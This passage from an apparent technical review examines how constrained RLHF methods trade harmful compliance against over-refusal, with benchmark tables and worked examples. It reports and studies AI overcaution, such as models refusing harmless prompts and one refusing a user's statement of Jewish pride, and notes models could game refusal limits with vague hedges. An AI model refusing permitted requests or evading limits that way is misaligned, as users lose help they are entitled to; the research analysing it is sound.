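Safe RLHF more than doubled the safety score but reduced the helpfulness score from 0.868 to 0.497. Kim and colleagues explain that the starting model often gave unsafe answers, which counted as helpful, while the two trained models gave safe responses to unsafe questions. They attribute the contrast with other measures of helpfulness to differences in what counts as helpful.

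This could also explain much of the disagreement with Dai and colleagues. The two studies also differed in that Dai and colleagues asked raters to compare responses instead of labelling each one separately, and trained their model for three rounds with new data each time. Neither result reliably measures over-refusal, because safety may require a model to be less helpful on unsafe questions.

Kim and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may favour safer responses when it is supposed to judge only helpfulness. This could have inflated Dai and colleagues' GPT-4 results, but it would not explain the even larger gain reported by their human raters.

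### Constrained models on harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues went on to test their models on XSTest, which provides a more direct measure. GPT-5.1 judged the responses, and both full and partial refusals of harmless prompts counted as over-refusal. The results covered several other methods:

- DPO is direct preference optimisation. One version used helpfulness preferences and another used harmlessness preferences.
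- SACPO and its variant P-SACPO are methods for training with a limit on average cost. For these, the researchers tested models that the methods' developers had released.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
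| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

The model trained with Safe RLHF refused only 8 of the 250 harmless prompts, slightly fewer than the model that learned from harmlessness preferences without a cost limit. This comparison therefore gives no sign that the limit itself caused over-refusal. The models trained with the three methods that limit average cost all refused fewer than 4% of the prompts.

The low rate for the model trained on harmlessness preferences is surprising, because Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models nearly always preferred refusals on XSTest. Those reward models were trained on Anthropic's early preference data, while Kim and colleagues used data from the Safe RLHF project, whose annotators were told to rank useful guidance above a bare refusal. This difference in labels may help explain the result. The starting model also matters, since a model that rarely refuses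 may keep answering even if a reward model would score a refusal higher.

These results are good evidence that training with a cost constraint doesn't have to produce widespread refusal, but they have limits. The Safe RLHF model still gave harmful responses to 31 of the 200 harmful prompts, so a stricter constraint might have led to more refusals. There was only one model per method, and 8 refusals among 250 prompts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 6.2% for the refusal rate. XSTest may also be too easy to reveal the problem, as Airavata's results suggest. The judge looked for full and partial refusals, so it might have missed responses that complied in form but contained little of use.

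Pandit and colleagues report a less favourable XSTest result for a Safe RLHF model. Human reviewers counted 221 correct answers, so if they used all 250 harmless prompts, the model failed to answer 29 of them (11.6%) correctly. Some of those responses may have been wrong rather than evasive, so this isn't strictly an over-refusal rate. Still, the gap between 3.2% and 11.6% shows how much an estimate can depend on the model and the people or judge assessing it.

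### Stricter constraints

SafeDPO is designed to solve the original, strict form of the problem, in which no response may be harmful. A limit on average harm, by contrast, lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. The ideal policy under the strict form has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, except that harmful responses have zero probability.

To approximate this, the method edits the preference data. If annotators found an unsafe response more helpful than a safe one, it reverses the pair so that the safe response is preferred. If both responses are unsafe, it discards the pair. It also adds a margin that pushes the probabilities of safe and unsafe responses further apart.

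In theory, this gives refusals no advantage over helpful answers without harmful content, which are also safe and should earn more reward. The 12.4% over-refusal rate must therefore come from something other than the ideal solution. Kim and colleagues suggest that strictly excluding unsafe responses may make the model cautious about harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. This fits evidence from other training experiments that refusals spread between similar prompts.

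Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO prevented 31 more harmful responses but refused 23 more harmless prompts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harms involved and on how often real users ask each kind of question. If users ask thousands of ordinary questions for every dangerous one, there would be many more needless refusals for each harmful response prevented than in this benchmark.

SafeDPO refused nearly four times as many harmless prompts on XSTest as Safe RLHF, yet human annotators gave the two models almost identical helpfulness ratings (0.499 and 0.497). Helpfulness ratings on mostly risky questions can therefore miss even a large increase in over-refusal.

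The theory behind SafeDPO assumes that the reference model has some chance of giving a safe response to every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a safe refusal is always possible. Refusals can therefore ensure that the problem has a solution, as they can with a limit on average cost.

A different kind of strictness appears in the work of Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They keep the limit on average cost but want strong statistical evidence that the trained model meets it. During training they use a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

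average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

K depends on the desired confidence and the number of sampled responses. In its basic form, with 1,000 responses, a standard deviation of 5 and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 0.26, which tightens the constraint only slightly. The researchers then enlarge this term to allow for repeated use of the same data. After training, they test the model on held-out prompts. If the upper estimate of its average cost is still too high, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

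Chittepu and colleagues prove that this procedure rarely returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. They also report that, across three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, it can improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods. But the guarantee covers only the cost score, so a model that always refused would pass easily if refusals scored low. Its costs would also vary little, which would keep its penalty for variation small.

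The meaning of the guarantee also depends on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues train theirs only on comparisons, without Safe RLHF's terms for safe and unsafe labels. Its scores therefore have no meaningful zero, so a language model can meet a limit of zero with high confidence even though that limit doesn't correspond to any human judgement of safety.

### Refusal rates in released models

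Al Hasan and Biswas's audit is the broadest comparison of released models. It covers 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and more than 7 million responses to four benchmarks. The table gives results for eight of the models, with XSTest rates recalculated using only the 250 harmless prompts.

| Model | OR-Bench, harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench, harmful compliance | XSTest, harmless prompts refused |
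|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.38% | 0% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.79% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 2.8% |

The Qwen 2.5 models had low rates of both over-refusal and harmful compliance on OR-Bench, so a model can reject harmful requests of this kind without heavy over-refusal. Airavata had high rates of both. Across the models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03) and concluded that they are effectively independent.

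That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, whose over-refusal rate was almost four times the next highest. Without it, the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.38. Among the remaining models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply less often with harmful ones, but with so few models this could be due to chance. The audit shows that refusal rates are a poor guide to any one model's safety, but it does not rule out a trade-off.

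An average refusal rate can also hide that a model refuses harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about demographic groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those about Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused a prompt in which the user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

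None of these figures describes the most capable systems in use today. The audit excluded proprietary models, and its open models included older generations such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. It also used only English prompts.

The audit also cannot show that a harm budget causes over-refusal, because it groups models by family, size and region, not by whether their developers trained them with one. Developers can also produce over-refusal by including many refusals in supervised training data, by using a single preference model that scores refusals highly, or by rewarding a guard model's safety score. The guard-only Qwen3-4B refused more than 95% of the time without any constraint.

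Al Hasan and Biswas argue that training done after pretraining shapes refusal more than a model's architecture does, because refusal rates are more stable within model families than between them. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The differences they found between families were not statistically significant. Rates also varied widely within the Llama family, where over-refusal on ToxiGen rose from 6.62% in Llama 2 to 17.08% in Llama 3, then fell to 8.61% in Llama 3.1. Even a consistent difference between Llama and Qwen could come from their pretraining data, refusal examples or reward models, since all three differ.

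## Changing the constraint: capped costs, helpfulness floors and limits on refusal

When a constraint limits only average cost, refusals that score far below zero help a model meet it, and nothing limits how often the model refuses. Researchers have tried three changes to the constraint. A capped cost gives every harmless response a score of zero, so a refusal gains nothing by seeming safer than a good answer. A helpfulness floor sets a minimum average reward, and a limit on refusal directly restricts how often the model refuses.

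Each constraint can be tested on the same worked example about a risky prompt. As before, the harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of +3, the safe helpful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, and the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −5. Their reference shares are 60%, 10% and 30%, respectively, and β = 1.

### Capping the cost at zero

The capped version of the problem is

maximise E[R] subject to E[max(C, 0)] ≤ b

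Harmful responses keep their scores, and all harmless responses count as zero, so very safe responses can no longer offset harmful ones.

In the worked example, only the harmful answer now has a cost. With a limit of 0.1, the model can give it at most once in 30 responses. Safe answers and refusals both have zero cost, so the other 29 responses split between them at the earlier odds of about 6.7 to 1 in favour of the safe answer.

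| Cost used in training | Multiplier | Harmful answer | Safe helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 1.0 | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Capped, limit of 0.1 | 2.0 | 3% | 84% | 13% |
| Capped, safe answer wrongly scored +1 | 4.1 | under 0.1% | 10% | 90% |

The first two rows have the same share of harmful answers, so the cap has replaced refusals with help without making the model more harmful. Raising the multiplier doesn't reverse this. As it grows, the shares approach 0%, 87% and 13%, whereas with uncapped costs refusals would approach 100%.

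The last row shows a false alarm, in which the cost model scores the safe answer at +1. The limit of 0.1 then allows that answer at most one time in ten, and the model refuses the rest of the time. The cap doesn't help because it leaves positive scores unchanged. Capping therefore makes the position of zero very important, and Safe RLHF's later cost models put about one response in seven on the wrong side of it.

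Capping the cost at 0 removes the model's incentive to stay well below 0, because responses scoring −0.1 and −10 then count the same. If the cost model slightly underestimates harm, a model trained with the cap may give many responses that are just over the true threshold for harm. Developers could keep a margin by capping at −1 instead, but safe answers scoring between −1 and 0 would then again have a higher cost than refusals.

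With capping, the solution also still depends on how often the reference model gives each kind of response. If the reference model gave the safe answer only 1% of the time and still refused 30% of the time, the capped solution would give the safe answer about 39% of the time and refuse about 58% of the time.

### Rectified policy optimisation

Peng and colleagues built a training method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), around the capped cost. They aim for the strict version of the problem, in which no response may have a positive cost. An average capped cost of zero is the same requirement, because a set of numbers that are never negative can average zero only if all of them are zero. Their objective is

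min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: −E[R] + β · KL + λ · E[max(C, 0)]

The method sorts each batch of sampled responses by the sign of their cost. For responses with a cost of zero or below, the optimiser uses only the reward. For the rest, it uses reward minus λ times cost, all divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale. Training therefore makes a refusal with a cost of zero or below less likely if its helpfulness reward is lower than the model's usual reward on that prompt.

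The penalty weight follows an unusual rule:

λ(next) = min(λ + α · average of max(C, 0), λmax)

With a limit of zero, λ can rise but never fall, because the average capped cost can never be below the limit. This would be worrying with an uncapped cost, where a high λ favours refusals, but with a capped cost it is harmless as long as the cost model scores good answers at or below zero. If the cost model wrongly scores good answers above zero, the penalty on those answers keeps growing until λ reaches its ceiling, even if the language model has stopped giving harmful responses.

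Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, both of which limit average cost. The table shows the change in average reward relative to the starting model, the average uncapped cost, and the share of responses with a cost of zero or less.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Scored harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% |
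| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% |

RePO had the highest share of harmless responses in both cases, and its reward rose where Safe RLHF's fell. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained all three models themselves. For Alpaca, they compared their model with versions that other teams had released, and scored them all with the reward and cost models that RePO had used in training.

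GPT-4 also preferred RePO, on a different mix of prompts. It chose the RePO version of Llama in 65.31% of comparisons with the starting model, and the starting model in 9.50%. For Safe RLHF, the figures were 43.99% and 23.06%. But GPT-4 judged 68.60% of the RePO model's responses safe, while the cost model had scored 91.46% as harmless. This gap is a reason not to assume that responses are harmless because the cost model scores them that way, though it doesn't show that the cost model was wrong, because the prompts differed.

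RePO doesn't reward responses for scoring below zero, yet its models' average cost was further below zero than that of models trained with Safe RLHF. This is partly because RePO's models gave fewer harmful responses, which raise the average. The rest of the gap suggests that responses this cost model rates as safe tend to score far below zero whether or not training rewards low scores. A very low average cost is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses too much.

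The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't quite test the cap alone, because RePO's λ cannot fall and Safe RLHF's can. Peng and colleagues describe it as such a test because the cap is the main difference between the methods. A cleaner test would use the capped cost with an ordinary multiplier and a small positive limit, so that λ could rise or fall.

The experiments' main results don't include a refusal rate for harmless prompts. The rise in reward is evidence against widespread evasion, because refusals usually get low reward. But the reward is averaged over mostly risky prompts, so it could rise even if the model became more reluctant to answer borderline questions. The experiments are consistent with the worked example's prediction that a cap should reduce over-refusal, but they don't test it.

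### Capping the average

Certifiable Safe RLHF, the method from Pandit and colleagues, also uses the function max(·, 0), but applies it to the average:

maximise E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − b, 0)

Pandit and colleagues use a penalty with a fixed weight, λ, that applies only when average cost exceeds the budget. Training also includes a KL penalty. They prove that a large enough λ keeps the overshoot below any chosen tolerance, and that a smaller tolerance needs a larger λ. In their experiments, they used a moderate λ chosen by trial.

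Where the cap is applied matters a lot, because a cap on the average still lets a refusal at −5 offset a harmful answer at +3. In the worked example, at a budget of −3, any fixed λ above 0.77 would lead to the same solution as an adjustable multiplier, with 65% refusals. Capping the average changes how the optimiser reaches the solution but not the solution itself. Pandit and colleagues say they chose to cap the average because they expected a limit on every response to make training brittle.

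Their classifier largely has the effect of a cap on each response, because its scores run only from 0 to 1 and no harmless response can score far below another. If it gave the harmful answer 1 and the other two responses 0, a limit of one-thirtieth would reproduce the 3%, 84% and 13% of the capped example. Actual scores vary even among responses that count as safe. The reply to the novelist scored 0.05 and a refusal to help obtain government data scored 0.35, so in this case the refusal is penalised more.

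Unlike the main results for RePO, this study includes a test on borderline prompts. On XSTest, human reviewers counted 225 correct answers and 191 correct refusals from the new model, compared with 221 and 179 from the Safe RLHF model. If the reviewers used all 250 harmless prompts, the share without a correct answer fell from 11.6% to 10%, a difference of four prompts that could easily be chance. The larger gain was in refusing harmful prompts. The method therefore seems to have made the model safer without making it refuse more harmless prompts, but there is little evidence that it fixed over-refusal.

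In head-to-head comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new model for helpfulness 602 times and the Safe RLHF model 503 times, with 67 ties. For harmlessness, they preferred the new model 677 times and the Safe RLHF model 455 times, with 40 ties. The new cost model may account for some of these gains.

A safety score can also overlook false statements in a refusal. In one published reply, the model was asked how to launder money through a business and answered that this was impossible because money laundering is illegal. It was right to decline, but the reason it gave is false, and a penalty on harm alone does not train the model to give a true one.

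### Setting a floor under helpfulness

A floor exchanges the roles of reward and cost:

minimise E[C] subject to E[R] ≥ f

The optimiser now minimises harm among policies whose helpfulness is at least f. A model that refuses everything fails this constraint if refusals score below f for helpfulness.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the solution for a fixed multiplier μ on reward is

p(y) ∝ q(y) × exp((μR(y) − C(y)) / β)

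Dividing the numerator and β by μ turns this into the formula for an ordinary harm budget, with a multiplier of 1/μ on cost and a KL weight of β/μ. A helpfulness floor therefore produces the same kind of policy as a harm budget, but it fixes the level of helpfulness and lets harm vary, rather than the reverse.

In the worked example, with uncapped costs and β = 1, the floor gives these results:

| Floor on average reward | Harmful answer | Safe helpful answer | Refusal |
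|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 2.5 | 30% | 43% | 27% |
| 3 | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| 3.5 | 58% | 39% | 3% |

A floor of 2.5 makes the safe answer the most common response, but 30% of responses are harmful. Harmful answers earn more reward than safe ones, so they also help meet the floor. Raising the floor from 2.5 to 3 replaces refusals mostly with harmful answers. A safe answer earns a reward of 3, so the model cannot meet a floor above 3 without giving some harmful answers.

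The capped solution from earlier has an average reward of about 2.66, above the floor of 2.5, with about a ninth as many harmful answers. Safety and a reward of 2.5 are therefore compatible in the example. The problem is that with uncapped costs, refusals still earn credit for scoring −5, which the optimiser uses to offset harmful answers that bring in reward.

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) study a floor of this kind for learning from a fixed set of comparisons. They present it as a way to guarantee one group a minimum level of welfare while serving another. In their experiment, the objective is a safety score and the floor applies to a helpfulness score.

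They used about 74,000 training examples and 7,000 test examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from the Safe RLHF project. Each example has a prompt, two responses, and labels for which response is safer and which is more helpful. A text-encoding model turned each prompt and response into a list of 768 numbers, and they fitted one linear score for safety and another for helpfulness. The reference policy chose between the two responses according to the probability Alpaca-7B assigned to each, adjusted for length.

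The floor depended on how much improvement was available. If H₀ is the reference policy's average helpfulness score and H₁ is the average from always choosing the more helpful response, then

floor = H₀ + 0.7 × (H₁ − H₀)

The new policy therefore had to close 70% of the gap. On the training data, average helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the floor of −0.647, and the safety score rose from −1.900 to −1.603. On the test data, helpfulness was −0.629, above the floor, and safety was −1.604.

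Both scores could rise because the reference policy hadn't selected for either quality. This shows that a helpfulness floor can leave room for better safety when a good response is already available. But the policy only chose between two existing responses, so it couldn't learn to refuse or hedge. The scores also came from the same linear models that guided the policy, not from people or a separate judge.

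The 70% rule would be dangerous in the worked example. The reference model's average reward is 2.7, and always giving the most helpful response, which is the harmful one, would raise it to 4. Closing 70% of that gap would require an average of 3.61, which would mean that at least 61% of responses were harmful. A floor based on the most helpful response is reasonable only if that response is usually safe. Basing the floor on the most helpful safe response would be better, although this again depends on a good cost model.

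A fixed floor also needs a meaningful zero, and reward scores learned from comparisons don't have one. Latham and Moharrami note that requiring a minimum improvement over the reference policy would avoid this problem. The 70% rule also avoids the problem on the prompts used to calculate it.

Their mathematical guarantees allow for errors in the learned scores. One of their algorithms raises the floor by the largest likely error in the helpfulness score, then searches for the smallest multiplier that meets the raised floor. If the scores satisfy the assumptions, the resulting policy meets the original floor with high probability. The guarantee covers only the average over a known set of prompts, so helpfulness on any single prompt can still fall below the floor. The experiment also used a step-size rule that the theorems don't cover.

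### Floors for harmless prompts only

If the helpfulness floor applies only to harmless prompts, harmful answers should not count towards it, as long as those prompts give the model little opportunity to cause harm. The harm budget would still apply to other prompts, and the two constraints would no longer conflict over the same responses.

The earlier example of a harmless question shows the effect without involving harmful answers. At a multiplier of 1, the model refuses the question 23% of the time and earns an average reward of 2.3. Because an answer earns 3 and a refusal earns nothing, a floor of 2.9 on the average reward would reduce refusals to about 3%.

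This can still make the model refuse more on risky prompts. With uncapped costs, the 23% of refusals on the harmless question helped lower the average cost. Replacing most of them with answers raises that question's average cost by 0.8. If harmless and risky prompts are equally common and share one budget that the model was only just meeting, the model has to lower the average cost on risky prompts by the same amount. Separate budgets would prevent this. So would a capped cost, because the answer and the refusal would both have a cost of zero.

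An average floor over harmless prompts also allows offsetting, because answers to easy questions can make up for refusals of borderline ones. Suppose a model answers nine easy questions, earning 3 each time, and refuses one borderline question, earning 0. Its average reward is 2.7, which meets a floor of 2.7. This worry is realistic, because in the reinforcement learning experiment by Xue and colleagues, refusals of maths problems disappeared while refusals of the hardest borderline prompts rose to 98%. A floor measured on maths problems would not have detected that rise.

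Developers could set a separate helpfulness floor for borderline prompts, or one for each prompt. They would have to define a per-prompt floor relative to other responses to the same prompt, because reward scores learned from comparisons have no common zero point across prompts. The floor might require each answer to score at least as well as the reference model's typical answer. That would work badly on prompts the reference model already refuses, because the trained model could meet the floor by refusing too.

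### Limiting the probability of refusal

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, constrain refusal itself. Their method doesn't use a reward model or a cost model in training. It starts from a model that is helpful but unsafe, and tries to preserve that model's behaviour on ordinary instructions while meeting two requirements:

- P(refusal | prompt) ≥ a, for every unsafe prompt
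- P(refusal | prompt) ≤ c, for every safe prompt

The objective is to minimise the KL divergence from the starting model on the ordinary instructions. The second requirement is meant to prevent over-refusal.

Both requirements apply to each prompt separately, so every training example has its own multiplier. If the model is too unlikely to refuse an unsafe prompt, only that prompt's multiplier rises. This keeps dangerous prompts from affecting training on harmless ones, as they can with a single multiplier. The method also adds a squared penalty for violations, which makes training more stable. The multipliers add almost nothing to the running time.

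The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on 1,000 long instruction-and-response examples from the Alpaca dataset, which also served as the safe prompts. For unsafe prompts, they drew about 12,000 examples from BeaverTails, split equally among the violence, financial crime and privacy categories. They kept only examples that at least three annotators had labelled, with all of them in agreement, and paired the unsafe prompts with standard refusals.

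They compared the pointwise method with versions that applied the same requirements only on average, and with SafeDPO. In the table, the win rate is the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which GPT-5.1 preferred a model's answers to ordinary instructions over the starting model's, so 50% means no loss of quality. The refusal rate is measured on held-out unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, and the last column gives the share of responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that a Safe RLHF cost model scored as harmless.

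| Model | Win rate | Unsafe prompts refused | Scored harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, safest setting | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average constraint, loose | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average constraint, strict | 41.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Pointwise constraint | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |

The models trained with the strict average constraint and the pointwise constraint were almost equally safe, but the pointwise model lost 5 points of win rate, compared with about 9 for the other. This is a modest advantage from what appears to be one run of each. The pointwise method had a clearer advantage in the worst cases. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, its average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 for the average constraint. In a separate search-ranking task, tightening an average constraint or raising a fixed penalty did little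 to improve the worst cases.

However, the win rate covers general instructions, few of which resemble harmful requests, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. Hounie and colleagues did not test their models on a benchmark of borderline prompts. The safe prompts in training were also ordinary instructions. Thousands of examples taught the model to refuse questions about violence, but none taught it to answer a question about killing a Python process. The limit on refusal may therefore hold for every safe prompt in the training set but fail on the borderline prompts that motivated it.

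The choice of unsafe prompts could add to the problem. BeaverTails labels each question and answer as a pair, so a question that received an unsafe answer can enter the training set as a prompt to refuse, even if a safe answer was possible. Requiring unanimous agreement removes many doubtful labels but doesn't prevent this.

### Reliance on fixed refusal phrases

A model can refuse in countless ways, so adding up the probabilities of all of them is impractical. Hounie and colleagues instead measure the average log probability per token of a given refusal text. For safe prompts, they cap this average at −2, which limits the geometric mean of the token probabilities to about 14%. A given ten-token refusal then has a probability of at most about two in a billion.

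That limit is very strict, but it covers only one text. A model could meet it by almost never outputting "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and instead replying that the matter is complicated and the user should consult an expert. The evaluation has the same weakness because it counts a response as a refusal only if it begins with one of a few phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

To see how much this could matter, suppose that half of the reference model's refusals in the worked example are contentless hedges, with the same reward and cost as open refusals. The reference model then gives each kind 15% of the time. With a cost budget of −3 and no limit on refusal, the trained model evades 65% of the time, as before. If developers limit open refusals to 20%, the solution becomes 14% harmful answers, 22% safe answers, 20% open refusals and 44% hedges. The limit reduces open refusals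 from 33% to 20%, but total evasion by only about 1 point.

A language-model judge could replace the fixed phrases and label any response that avoids the substance of a request. This would need a judge like the stricter one that Kim and Kim tested, which agreed well with human labels. The judge's label isn't a smooth function of the trained model's probabilities, so developers would have to sample responses and use reinforcement learning, as they do for cost. The easiest way around the limit would then be to produce evasions that the judge misses.

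### What each constraint needs to know about a prompt

A capped cost depends only on whether the response is harmful, so the same rule can apply to a recipe, a borderline question and a request for a weapon without labeling the prompts. An overall helpfulness floor doesn't need prompt labels either, but it must be set at a meaningful level of reward. A floor for harmless prompts and a limit on refusal both require knowing which prompts should be answered.

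Such labels are easy to get for clear cases, and developers need them only during training. Borderline prompts are harder to label because people often disagree about which label is right. Hounie and colleagues' filter discards examples on which annotators disagreed, which makes the labels cleaner but removes evidence about difficult cases. A binary label also cannot represent a dangerous request that has a good safe answer, such as an explanation of the risk. Requiring a high probability of refusal there rules out the safe answer along with the harmful one.

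The constraints also behave differently when a model cannot meet all of them. If only the cost is capped, the model can nearly always comply by refusing, as long as the cost model scores refusals at or below zero, so any conflict reduces helpfulness. If there is only a helpfulness floor, the cost is just part of the objective, so setting the floor too high produces harm instead. Latham and Moharrami's cautious algorithm stops and reports a problem if it cannot find a policy that is sure to meet the floor, but it has no similar check for safety.

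Using several constraints together can make the problem impossible. In the worked example with uncapped costs, a budget of −3 requires refusals to exceed harmful answers by 50 percentage points. No policy can meet that budget and also keep refusals, including hedges, below 20%. A helpfulness floor of 2.5 is also out of reach, because the highest average reward compatible with the budget is 1.5. An optimiser with ordinary multipliers would keep raising the weights on both constraints, and the final model would depend on step sizes and on when training stopped. With a budget of 0, a 20% limit on refusals can be met, giving 45% harmful answers, 35% safe answers and 20% refusals. Compared with the budget alone, adding the limit raises safe answers by 12 points and lowers harmful answers and refusals by 6 points each.

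Hounie and colleagues handle conflicts by relaxing each requirement. Every example may violate its requirement by some allowance, and the objective includes a penalty on the square of that allowance. Large violations are therefore penalised much more than small ones, and the optimiser gives the largest allowances to examples where meeting the requirement would worsen the objective most. The penalty also stops the multiplier from growing indefinitely when an example's requirement can't be met.

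In their experiments, reducing the penalty weight from 20 to 10 and then to 5 raised the win rate from 46.8% to 48.4% and then 49.9%, but it cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 73.0% to 49.3% and then 21.0%. Because the objective was to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model, the easiest way to improve it was to refuse fewer unsafe requests. If the starting model refused too much, the same allowances could instead preserve its needless refusals.

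A model that meets a constraint on every training prompt may still violate it on new prompts. When Hounie and colleagues first used PKU-SafeRLHF for the safety data, their method changed the probabilities of unsafe responses on the training examples but barely changed them on the test examples. After seeing this, they switched to the larger BeaverTails dataset.

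## Rewards and training prompts that favour safe help

Developers can also discourage evasion without a separate cost budget, by changing the reward so that safe help earns more than a refusal or by training on more prompts that deserve an answer. OpenAI has published two methods of changing the reward, and academic researchers have combined new rewards with new mixes of prompts.

### Rules about responses

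*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained at OpenAI that had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The paper traces the problem to the human comparisons used to train its reward model. Annotators rated four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the badly rated responses. Refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's comparisons, yet the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

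The researchers fixed the data by replacing one imperfect response to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next model no longer refused everything. This is direct evidence that reward models need examples that rank needless refusals below good answers.

Mu and colleagues' main proposal relies much less on human comparisons. It starts from a written policy that assigns one of three responses to each kind of request:

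- A hard refusal, for requests such as criminal advice, is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- A soft refusal, for requests about self-harm, acknowledges the user's emotional state but declines to describe methods.
- Compliance is for harmless requests, including those on sensitive subjects, such as classifying a hateful text.

A language model then grades each response against true-or-false statements, called propositions. These include that the response refuses, that it judges the user, and that it gives a complete and accurate answer. Another proposition covers replies that don't follow from the conversation, such as a sudden question about pizza, so the rules can penalise some deflections as well as open refusals.

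Rules use the propositions to rank responses. In a simplified version, if the policy requires compliance, a complete answer ranks first, an incomplete one second and a refusal last. If the policy requires a hard refusal, a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above compliance.

During reinforcement learning, the grades add to the ordinary reward:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

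R comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is mostly the grader's estimated probability that a proposition is true, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses of different quality to each prompt and minimised this loss over pairs of them:

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

The loss reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. Because R is part of the total, the fitted weights can correct a particular reward model's mistakes. Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal.

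The table compares three models of about GPT-4's size. Members of the research team judged responses to 353 prompts for the first two columns of results. The last column gives automatic scores, based on the propositions, for responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Safety training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | No disallowed content, WildChat |
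|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Repaired human data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Rule-based rewards removed most of the over-refusal that remained with the repaired human data, but the resulting model was less safe. On the WildChat prompts, about 4% of its responses contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human data. Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for the human data and 95.8 for no safety training. The model without safety training scores so high because about four-fifths of the 353 prompts were harmless.

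The rules also helped when the researchers added them to the more cautious reward model trained on human safety data, reducing over-refusal in a medium-sized model by about 16 percentage points. But the over-refusal measure counts any response to a harmless request as a success unless it's a refusal, so it doesn't show how many of those responses were vague.

Over-refusal also fell as the grader grew larger. The smallest grader judged the propositions correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest, and models trained with small graders mostly learned to refuse.

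### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Even a model that follows these rules perfectly will give a bare apology to many risky requests, because the policy treats a hard refusal as ideal. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completion training, which rewards the model for finding something safe and useful to say instead (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

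Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the first in full but refused the second, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. They argue that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent, when the danger lies in what the response contains.

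Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A new model learns to imitate both when given only the prompt. It learns to choose among a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with two scores, each between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation and somewhere in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h covers direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a relevant alternative or a well-explained refusal. The reward is their product:

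r = h · s

Invented scores for four responses to the firework request show how this works.

| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
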